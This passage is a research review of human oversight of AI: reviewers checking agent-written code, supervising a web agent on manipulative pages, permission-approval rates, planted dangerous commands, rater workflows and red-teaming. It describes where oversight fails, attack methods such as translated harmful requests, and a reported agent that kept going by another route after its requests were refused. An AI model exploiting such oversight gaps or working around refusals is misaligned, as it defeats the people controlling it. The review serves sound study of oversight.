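| Perceived oversight | How carefully and successfully reviewers think they checked | Ratings of confidence and thoroughness |
| Behavioural oversight | What reviewers visibly did to check the work | Reading code, running tests, rereading requirements, questioning the agent |
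| Effective oversight | Whether the checking dealt with the error | Whether they fixed the defect |

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond running the compulsory checks. But they examined a risk connected with the task's requirements in only 40 cases, and produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35. They understood what that evidence meant in 30 cases and fixed the defect in 26. They fixed it in another two cases without a targeted test.

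The checking went wrong, for example, in a billing task where the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's balance but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or running a sensible test with a cancelled charge might not reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants who asked the agent to "check the code" did some checking, but without deciding what might be wrong.

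### Why thoroughness was the better guide

Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work. These ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 when they fixed the silent defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed.

A likely reason is that people can observe their own effort. A reviewer knows whether she ran extra tests but not whether she missed a defect. When participants felt more thorough than usual, they had generally spent longer and run the code more often. But the ratings were useful only for comparing one person's tasks with each other. People who generally rated themselves highly were not reliably more thorough than those who gave themselves low ratings, so an employer could not use the ratings to rank reviewers.

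Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference overstates how much longer successful reviewers spent looking. Finding a defect may also have made people feel more thorough in retrospect. Successful reviewers were not typing for 62 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for the others, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A record of keystrokes and clicks would miss much of that work.

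After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had worked. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, while their average confidence on these tasks barely moved, from 4.17 to 4.09. They were no more likely to make additional checks, but the checks were better targeted. Feedback about missed errors may help reviewers fix more defects without changing their confidence much. But practice could also explain the improvement, because everyone received the feedback.

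An obvious failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

All the participants instructed the agent, could change its code and decided when to hand the code over. Because the study did not vary how much say they had, it cannot show that having a say caused their confidence. Seeing the code pass its checks might have reassured anyone. A comparison with yoked controls, who would see the same work but have no say in it, could separate the two explanations.

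### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

Websites can also mislead an agent through dark patterns, designs that steer visitors into choices they might not otherwise make. One example is a pre-ticked consent box for sharing personal data. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's web agent, Operator, on eight others. They watched recordings of Operator, letting the video run to approve its actions or skipping ahead to object.

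People avoided the manipulation 72 per cent of the time when working alone and 85 per cent when supervising, averaged over the 16 designs. With the ticked boxes, avoidance rose from 33 to 80 per cent. Tang and colleagues write that people were less likely to fall for the design in 14 of the 16 tasks, but in the rates they report, avoidance rose in ten, stayed the same in four and fell in two.

Supervisors did better even though they noticed less manipulation. They reported seeing none in 66 per cent of tasks, compared with 59 per cent when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected and ignored the rest of the page. Supervisors often avoided harm by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This suggests that they were more willing to object, but there is no sign that they were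 better at telling a manipulative page from a harmless one. The study can't measure that ability, d′, because every website contained a manipulation, so no objection could be a false alarm.

Operator itself also accounts for part of the supervisors' success. Working without a supervisor in an earlier phase, it had avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. A supervisor could therefore avoid those 11 by doing nothing. On the other five, average avoidance was 33 per cent for people working alone and 54 per cent for supervisors. This difference is still sizeable, but the agent's questions showed supervisors when to pay attention. A test of the effect of having a say would compare supervisors who can stop the agent with others who can only watch it.

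### How often people approve permission requests

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its requests to run a command or change a file, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The earlier figure, from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was 93 per cent. Anthropic argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex.

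Reviewers who approve nearly every request may well do so out of fatigue, but the approval rate alone can't establish this, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses those 10 and approves 99 per cent. A reviewer who refuses 10 requests at random also approves 99 per cent, but on average catches only 1 per cent of the harmful ones. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's automated reviewer, which never gets tired, also approves about 99 per cent of the requests it receives.

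The rate also depends on which requests reach the user. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and about half of the people who use it from the command line have written rules that approve certain commands automatically. The 97 per cent excludes actions that users have allowed in advance in either of these ways. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, more experienced users give the agent more freedom.

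*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep working. A long run of approvals therefore does not show that someone has come to trust the agent. Proposed systems that would learn from past approvals what to allow in future could treat a tired user's approvals as considered preferences.

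Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent submits for approval. A plan is easier to read than a technical command, and it comes when changing course is still easy. But people also reject plans because they have thought of something better, so neither a high rejection rate nor a high approval rate measures how well they detect errors.

### Planting a dangerous command

Anthropic also measured directly how often people catch errors. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

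Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where a destructive command could not damage anything of their own. People might read more carefully when their own files are at risk, but they would have to be far more careful to match the automated check.

Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start.

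The testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. If they had made the same decisions as a second check after auto mode, they would have raised detection from 89.0 to only 89.6 per cent. They might have done better in that role, since a person has more reason to read each request when receiving a few suspicious ones than when receiving hundreds of routine ones.

Some requests lack the information a reviewer needs, so attention alone would not solve every problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports and finds uninformative approval requests in 31 of them. These requests showed commands but not their effects on the user's files. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. A user who reads such a request carefully may feel that she has checked it without knowing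 what it will do.

Refusing an agent's requests can also leave an overseer unsure whether it is respecting their limits. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, after which the agent carried on by another route. The practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit the refusals were meant to set.

### Rules written in advance

People want to approve some actions even when they have no complaint about the result. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use an agent for five tasks. Students most wanted to be asked first when the agent was sending an email to a professor (4.65 out of 5), and they also trusted it least on that task (3.10). They regretted letting the agent act without showing them what it was about to do, even when they rated the output a success. Pochampally and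 colleagues call this delegation regret. A permission request can prevent it by respecting the user's authority, whether or not the user would have caught an error.

Being asked about every action is tiring, so an alternative is to let users write rules beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions. The third group first wrote a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. Each rule allowed the agent to act without asking, required it to ask first, or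 forbade it to act.

People who wrote rules had an extra form of process control, but they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who judged each action as it came (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model did.

The rules were not too permissive. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group, participants had personally approved 133. Fatigue is not a good explanation either, because they received about 11 requests on average, compared with 18 for people who judged every action. Perhaps a request seemed safer to them when it followed from their own rule, as if some of the checking had already been done. However, Yan did not set out to measure confidence, and warns that the experiment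 can't isolate the effect of writing the rules because the three arrangements differed in several ways.

Choosing "ask" was reasonable for three of the four kinds of action, since the assigned tasks also required some spending, sending and deleting. But both actions that involved private information went beyond the user's request, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without interfering with the task.

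## Raters who commit first, ask questions or write the criteria

Raters judge AI outputs so that a developer can train or test a model. A rater might mark a sentence as accurate or inaccurate, choose the better of two answers, or score a summary against a list of criteria. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, the model learns to produce more of what raters approved. Raters who keep missing the same kind of error therefore teach the model to make it, while a reviewer at work who misses an error lets one bad output through.

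Developers can also have AI models do the rating. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that human labels are expensive, while machine labels can be brittle. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language models checked feedback on faulty computer programs. Most of them recognised over 96 per cent of the correct feedback but typically less than 25 per cent of the wrong feedback. A rater at exactly 96 and 25 per cent would have a d′ of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 1.2, meaning that it had some ability to tell right from wrong but would seldom call feedback wrong.

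People therefore still do much of this work, and developers can give them a say in it. Raters can answer before they see an AI's view, question the AI, discuss cases with other raters, or write the criteria.

### Answering before seeing the AI's view

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick, habitual judgement and makes people think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 online workers. Each worker looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the three forcing designs, people answered first and could revise after seeing the suggestion, clicked a button to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it.

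| | No AI | AI with explanation | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Would like to use the system often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trusted the AI's suggestions (1 to 5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

With a forcing design, people corrected more than three times as many of the AI's errors, but they still did much worse on the meals it got wrong than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy did not improve, because people also rejected more good suggestions. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72 per cent of the time with immediate explanations and 67 per cent with forcing.

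The evidence is mixed for the claim in the paper's abstract that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that best reduced overreliance. People who trusted and liked the system more caught fewer of its errors. But as a group, the forcing designs were rated significantly more complex, not significantly less trusted or liked. The three forcing designs also did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show that committing to an answer works better than having time to think.

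*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of committing first on professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each. Eleven saw an AI's verdicts along with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the verdicts, and could then change it.

| | Saw the AI at once | Committed first |
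|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Overall accuracy (the AI alone: 94%) | 91% | 90% |
| Right when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Right when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Found the AI useful | 36% of images | 17% of images |
| Felt the AI raised their confidence (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 3.0 |

*On the findings about which radiologists are least likely to disagree.

Committing first made the radiologists less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Those who committed first overrode 66 per cent of its wrong verdicts and 6 per cent of its right ones, compared with 62 and 4 per cent for those who saw the AI at once. With these as the hit and false-alarm rates, d′, which measures how well the radiologists told wrong verdicts from right ones, was about 2.0 for those who committed first and 2.1 for the others. The criterion, which measures reluctance to override,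 was 0.57 for those who committed first and 0.72 for the others. So committing first seems to have made the radiologists more willing to disagree with the AI but no better at judging when to do so. The groups were very small, so these are only rough estimates.

Once they had committed, the radiologists hardly ever changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 judgements, which is about 5 per cent of the cases where they and the AI differed. But committing first doesn't always make people stubborn. The students who solved Cohen and colleagues' puzzles alone before seeing an AI's answer became much more accurate once they saw it. Perhaps experts have more faith in their first answers than students do.

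The radiologists also said whether they would ask a colleague for a second opinion. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who saw the AI's output at once would have asked in 11 per cent of cases, and those who committed first in 6 per cent. For critical findings, the figures were 22 and 9 per cent. Since the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, a disagreement was a good reason to ask. Even so, the lower rates among those who committed first may not reflect misplaced confidence, because both groups gave similar estimates of how likely their findings were to be real, and a few radiologists never wanted a second opinion at all.

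### Questioning the AI

A rater who can't check an answer herself might ask the AI about it. Researchers have studied this mostly through debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person judges which answer is right. They compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model defends an answer that is wrong half the time and the judge can ask it questions.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people judged debates between AI models about science-fiction stories that only the models could read. The models were versions of GPT-4-Turbo, which are now long outdated. They could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Judges read a finished transcript in fixed debates, but could comment or ask a question after each round in interactive ones.

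Khan and colleagues report that judges were right 88 per cent of the time both with fixed debates and with interactive ones, where judges could ask questions. This surprised the researchers, because a judge can use questions to steer the debate towards whatever she is unsure about. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 per cent of the time.

The fixed consultancies in Khan and colleagues' study were close to a yoked control for the interactive ones. In the interactive version, the judge questioned the consultant, while in the fixed version GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions and the judge only read the exchange. Judges' accuracy, confidence and calibration did not differ significantly between the two versions, so the study gives no sign that asking the questions raises confidence more than accuracy. But it had only 21 judges, and the transcripts also differed between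 versions because a person and a model ask different questions.

The judges' mistakes suggest why questions helped so little. In 74 per cent of the consultancies that misled a judge, the judge had failed to get key evidence from the consultant. A judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know which passage to ask for. If no contrary evidence appears, she can't tell whether the consultant is hiding it or none exists. In the debates, judges most often reached the wrong verdict because the model with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly.

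*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer has the same kind of exchange as a consultancy judge, and people at work are usually in that position. The paper's method relies on checks the person carries out, and its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person does the check wrongly. By that standard, a question is useful if the reply gives the rater something she can check.

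Later studies have used harder topics and stronger models. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) measured judges' calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability of being right and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better. Judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after a consultancy, when many were overconfident. They would have scored 0.25 by saying 50 per cent every time. The study compared hearing one model with hearing two, not judges who could ask questions with judges who couldn't, so the likely cause is hearing only one side.

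In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology. Judges chose between two statements, then chose again after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among judges who had a consultancy instead, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so some of the improvement after debates could have come from people who began below chance and changed their minds at random. With about 92 judges, the 95 per cent interval around the 57.6 per cent figure runs from roughly 47 to 68 per cent.

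A consultant that must defend a wrong answer half the time is also an unusually bad adviser. In the two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (2025), the model was instead free to give its own best answer. Groups that received structured help with overseeing the model did no better overall than groups that simply talked to it. The researchers knew of no published test in which human judges had done better with such help than by freely consulting a modern model.

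### Discussing cases with other raters

Heath and Gonzalez found that discussion made people more confident in their decisions but no more accurate. For raters, accuracy seems to depend on what they have to discuss.

*Cicero* (2018) tested online workers on tasks with known answers. In one, they identified how the people and places in a sentence were related. Back-and-forth discussion raised individual accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, while a single exchange of arguments raised it by 6.8. In a word-association task with many possible answers, discussion raised accuracy from 66.7 to 98.8 per cent.

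Carro and colleagues found no such benefit. Some judges read a debate and then discussed it in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it. Other judges discussed the debate with two language models, and their accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, which was not a significant change.

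Koriat's finding that discussion favours the common view can't easily explain this difference. Before discussion, about two-thirds of the answers were right in the word task and nearly as many among Carro and colleagues' judges, so on average the common view was right in both. A more likely explanation is that *Cicero*'s workers could point to a particular word that others could check, while Carro and colleagues' judges had little to tell one another because they had all read the same debate and none was an expert. But the experiments differed in many other ways, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

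Raters can also combine their judgements without talking. Carro and colleagues regrouped individual answers and counted them as votes. After a debate, a simple majority was right 62.5 per cent of the time, and a vote weighted by each judge's confidence was right 65.3 per cent of the time. These were the best results in the study, but individual judges in the same data were right 61.3 per cent of the time, so voting added between 1 and 4 points. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, confidence-weighted votes raised accuracy in debates from 88 per cent to between 95 and 98.

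Most of this contrast is arithmetic. If three raters make mistakes independently and each is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The formula gives 96 per cent for p = 0.88 and 66 per cent for p = 0.61. Voting therefore helps most when raters are already good. It helps less than the formula predicts if raters tend to make the same mistakes.

Weighting votes by confidence makes sense only if confident people are right more often, and in both studies they were. Carro and colleagues' judges were right 74 per cent of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after the debate. Raising the cut-off to 85 improved accuracy by only one point and left about a quarter of the judgements.

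### Writing and revising the criteria

*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) studied developers who wrote criteria for a language model's outputs and graded examples. They kept changing the criteria as they graded, which the paper calls criteria drift. Reading the outputs closely helped them refine what they wanted. Teachers do the same when they adjust a marking scheme after seeing which mistakes students make.

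Suppose a rater is grading 100 summaries of medicine leaflets. After grading 40, she notices one that leaves out a serious side effect, and she adds a rule against such omissions. If six of the first 40 have the same fault and she doesn't re-grade them, the developer will train the model on six bad summaries marked as good and later ones marked as bad for the same omission. *Who Validates the Validators?* suggests that having people re-grade outputs after their criteria change could make grades more accurate and consistent. It adds that a new model or prompt can produce different outputs and cause the criteria to drift again.

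Accuracy is hard to define here because the criteria determine which outputs are errors. The rater who added the rule about side effects had learned something from the outputs. Another rater might drop a rule because so many outputs break it, and also feel that she had refined her criteria. An accuracy score based on her final criteria would not reveal the problem. To test whether her changes improved the criteria, a colleague who has not seen her grades could apply the old and new versions to the same outputs, and someone who will use the summaries could judge which set of grades is better.

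People who write rules may also still apply them poorly. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote rules for an agent blocked less of its overreach than people who judged each action without any. The rule writers wrote their rules before seeing any of the agent's actions, whereas the developers revised theirs as they went. Letting criteria change may therefore help, but no experiment has compared fixed and changing criteria on errors with known answers.

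### Which kind of AI help made raters more accurate

Raters can also get help from an AI without simply accepting its answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers Gemini gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Specially trained raters supplied the answer key. An AI fact-checker built on Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 87.7 per cent of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1 per cent for ordinary online raters working alone.

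Jain and colleagues first divided the work between the AI and human raters. On the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5 per cent of the time, while the human raters' majority vote was right 71.3 per cent of the time. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

They then showed raters different parts of the fact-checker's work on these difficult sentences. The table gives the average accuracy of individual raters.

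| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | – | – |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45%* |
| Two full outputs arguing opposite sides | 64.9% | – | – |

*Calculated from the other two figures in the row.

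Search results with selected quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy. When the AI also gave its reasoning and verdicts, raters did better if it was right and much worse if it was wrong. Search results and quotations alone helped when the AI's verdict would have been right and did no harm when it would have been wrong, presumably because raters still had to reach their own conclusion.

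The evidence for this benefit is not strong. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help with no help, but did not adjust the p-value for quotations (.023) for the number of comparisons. If none of the nine had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below .05 would still be 37 per cent. In a further round, raters with quotations judged the difficult sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent. But many of those raters had practised in earlier rounds, which the researchers acknowledge may have helped.

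In a later round, raters from the same pool had improved at the task, and those without help judged 82.7 per cent of all the sentences correctly. The quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, perhaps because raters were by then finding the same evidence themselves. Seeing the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, made raters less accurate.

The raters also stated their confidence in each judgement on a four-point scale, but Jain and colleagues did not analyse these ratings. Comparing the confidence ratings with accuracy would show whether the AI's verdicts made raters more confident when they were wrong.

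### New evidence or mere involvement

In many of the results, accuracy rose when a step gave raters new evidence or produced an independent judgement, but not when it only involved them more in the process. Quotations from sources and discussion of a text that everyone could check raised accuracy. Accuracy didn't measurably improve when judges questioned debaters about a story the judges couldn't read, or discussed a debate they had all just read.

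We need to classify a step before looking at its results, or we could explain any success afterwards as "new evidence". We can ask whether the step could tell the rater something she didn't already know, or whether it records her view before anyone else's can influence it. When we classify steps this way, several results don't fit the explanation well.

| Step | Could bring evidence or an independent view? | Result |
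|---|---|---|
| Waiting 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion | No, unless people used the time to form a view | No significant difference from committing first |
| Diagnosing before seeing the AI | Yes, an independent view | Accuracy 90%, against 91% |
| Seeing search results only | Yes, evidence | No significant gain |
| Seeing quotations along with the AI's verdict | Yes, evidence | Worse when the AI was wrong |
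| Questioning debaters | Yes, if they reveal a new passage | The same accuracy as reading a fixed debate |

New evidence therefore doesn't guarantee better judgement. Raters have to notice it, and a verdict shown beside it can distract them from its content. An independent judgement is also of limited use if the person who made it is the only one who decides how to handle a disagreement. The radiologists kept their own view nearly every time, so each pair of radiologist and AI gained little from having two opinions.

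Involvement also did not reliably raise confidence in these studies. The radiologists who committed first felt the AI added less to their confidence and found it less useful. The studies suggest that raters' satisfaction is a poor basis for choosing between workflows, since people may dislike a step that helps them catch errors.

### Designing the rater's work

A second rating is more useful when the second rater can't see the first one's answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and each rater catches 60 per cent of the errors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the good outputs. One rater catches 30 errors and raises about 48 false alarms. If a second rater works blind and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them flags 42 of the errors and about 93 of the good outputs, so a third person has to review about 135 outputs. If the second rater sees the first one's answers and agrees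 with them all, the pair still catches only 30 errors.

Adding raters improves accuracy less than it would if their mistakes were independent, because some errors are hard for everyone. In Jain and colleagues' first experiment, each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average. The majority of five independent raters, each right 75 per cent of the time, would be correct about 90 per cent of the time, but the actual majority was correct 80.6 per cent of the time. A second rater is therefore more valuable if they have different expertise or sources. An AI can serve as a second rater, but one that flags only a quarter of the errors, as many did in *Beyond Consensus*, would raise the number caught from 30 to 35 even if its mistakes were independent of the person's.

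When an AI also judges the output, the rater should record her own answer first, and someone else should review any disagreement. Asking her to reconsider may not help much if she behaves like the radiologists. If she needs help reaching her answer, quotations with links to their sources are a better starting point than a verdict. The developer should retest this help as raters gain experience, since it may stop working or start to do harm.

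Discussion is most likely to help when raters have already recorded separate answers, disagree, and can point to something in the output or its sources. The developer should keep the original answers to check whether discussion corrected more mistakes than it caused. When raters change the criteria, they should re-grade a sample of earlier outputs, and then the rest if many of those grades change.

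Raters can't learn from any of these steps how many errors they miss. To find out, the developer can plant errors among the ordinary outputs and ask raters how confident they are in each judgement. Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the share one rater catches. If she catches 10, the 95 per cent interval for that share runs from about 28 to 72 per cent, compared with 40 to 60 per cent if she catches 50 out of 100. The developer also has to remove the planted errors before using the ratings for training.

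Raters should then see which errors they missed and how sure they had been. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed more hidden defects after learning how their earlier solutions had done, but practice may have been the reason. A developer with many raters could test this by giving feedback to only a random half at first. If those raters catch more of the next set of planted errors than the others do, without raising more false alarms, the feedback has made them better at finding errors. If they only become less sure of themselves, it may have improved their calibration but not their error detection.

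## Red-teamers who choose their own attacks

Planted errors can show how many mistakes a rater misses, but only of the kinds somebody thought to plant. To find other kinds, developers use red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses.

Red-teamers can have more say than most overseers. They may choose which weaknesses to look for and devise the attacks. This is process control, because their inputs shape what the system produces. They may also judge whether each attack succeeded and recommend whether to release the system. Unlike raters, who have to judge the outputs they are given, a red-teamer can spend a week testing a system where it is strongest and then report that it is sound.

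### Judging one's own attacks

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 American online workers try to make Anthropic's models say harmful things. The workers chose their own topics and rated each attack's success from 0 to 4. They made 38,961 attacks, and three reviewers later rated a random sample of 1,000 on the same scale.

The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Among the tester and the three reviewers, kappa was 0.32 on the full scale and 0.49 when ratings of 3 or 4 counted as success and the rest as failure. Among the reviewers alone, the success-or-failure kappa was 0.55. Three of the six possible pairs include the tester, so if all pairs count equally, agreement between testers and reviewers was about 0.43, somewhat lower than among the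 reviewers.

Kappa doesn't show whether testers claimed success too often or noticed harm that reviewers overlooked. Testers also asked for specialist information in some attacks, and Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether the workers had the expertise to tell if the answers were dangerous.

The choice of judge affected the study's conclusions. Testers' own ratings showed no clear trend with model size. An automated harmlessness score showed that models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, but the developers had trained those models to maximise that score.

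Automated judges disagree with one another too. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight of them to the same 1,040 responses from two models. The judges all agreed on 928 responses and split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 that one of the researchers had labelled as successful attacks. One judge found significantly more successful attacks on the newer model, another tended to find more on the older one, and the researcher's labels showed little difference between the models. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, while others count only output that could plausibly cause harm. An attacker who scores her own work could adopt either standard without saying so.

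### Free choice and assigned targets

The workers in Ganguli and colleagues' study left gaps in what they tested. About 50 of them produced roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, and some reused a template with a few words changed. Nobody attacked the models' ability to write code. Anthropic staff, testing informally, found a successful type of attack that is missing from the data. The workers' freedom to choose their attacks may not be the only cause, because Anthropic paid most of them per set of five conversations, which rewards quick repetition.

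Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, gave testers more structure and paid them for their time. The 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a Google model. They received randomly generated instructions on which safety rule to make the model break, how hard to push and what kind of use to imitate. Some instructions also named a demographic group to target. Testers still chose the topic.

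To compare coverage, the researchers took up to 4,000 conversations from each of four sources and sorted them into 20 topic clusters. One source was a public contest at DEF CON, a hacking conference, and another was a set of real conversations that users had flagged as unsatisfactory. The percentages below are based on the number of conversations in each cluster.

| Source | Share in its three largest clusters | Share about advice and recommendations |
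|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's workers, open instructions | 52% | 0.5% |
| DEF CON contest, open instructions | 43% | 0.4% |
| STAR, assigned targets | 56% | 1.3% |
| Real conversations flagged by users | 55% | 30% |

The assignments steered testers well, since STAR's largest clusters concerned gender and race, as the researchers intended, but the assignments did not spread the attacks more evenly over topics. The paper's abstract says the instructions improved coverage, but its discussion concludes only that open instructions did not give broader coverage than structured ones. The comparison also used existing datasets about different models, so it can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

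All three groups of testers largely missed the topic that users flagged most often. Flags are an imperfect measure of harm, because users may have flagged answers that were merely unhelpful. Still, the result suggests that testers can miss the topics where users have problems, whether they choose their own attacks or work from a list of targets.

STAR also gives a reason to separate attacking from judging. When the rule concerned hate speech, reviewers from the targeted group said the model had broken it in 50 per cent of cases, against 41 per cent for other reviewers. Testers from the targeted group were not significantly better at making the model break the assigned rule (26 per cent, against 29 per cent for other testers). A developer could therefore let testers choose their attacks and still have other people judge the results, ideally with blind second ratings.

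Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may find it harder to use their expertise under fixed instructions, and suggest giving them assigned targets as starting points. Free choice is valuable mainly because an expert may know of a danger that nobody has put on the list.

### People and automated attackers

Developers can also have one model attack another. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) proposed this because writing tests by hand limits the number and variety of failures that people find. Studies cited in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) report that automated attackers have since come to find more weaknesses than people do on standard safety benchmarks, at lower cost.

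Gaikwad argues that this victory holds only within a list of harms that people drew up. A program can search the list thoroughly without detecting that a harm is missing from it. To illustrate this, he sent 75 harmful requests to an open-weight model in English and five other languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 in the 375 translated tests (9.3 per cent). One program translated the requests and another judged the answers, so some of the 35 may be mistakes. The translated tests also repeat the same 75 requests, so they provide less independent evidence than 375 different requests would.

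The experiment supports the claim that English tests miss failures, but it doesn't show that only people can find them. Gaikwad's contribution was deciding to try other languages, and software did nearly all the work after that. Deciding where to look is the hardest part of red-teaming to reduce to instructions.

Automated attackers also differ in how widely they search. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 automated attempts to break into the same deliberately vulnerable computer system. One model succeeded fully in 85 per cent of its runs. Another did so in 56 per cent, but took 98 different routes in 100 runs. A developer who chose the attacker with the higher success rate could learn about fewer ways to break into the system.

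### What 300 clean tests can show

Suppose a tester runs 300 tests and the system passes them all. If the tests are independent random samples of the system's actual use, and its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 per cent

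The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, assuming the tester recognises every failure. If she recognises only half of them, the limit doubles to about 2 per cent.

The limit does not hold when testers choose what to try. If 4 per cent of customers' questions are about refunds, a customer-service system that answers half of those wrongly and everything else correctly will fail 2 per cent of the time. A random sample of 300 questions would miss the problem only about 0.2 per cent of the time, but a tester who never thinks of refunds will miss it however many questions she asks. A tester who suspects refunds will see far more failures than customers do. Her results are more useful for repairing the system, but they don't measure its failure rate either.

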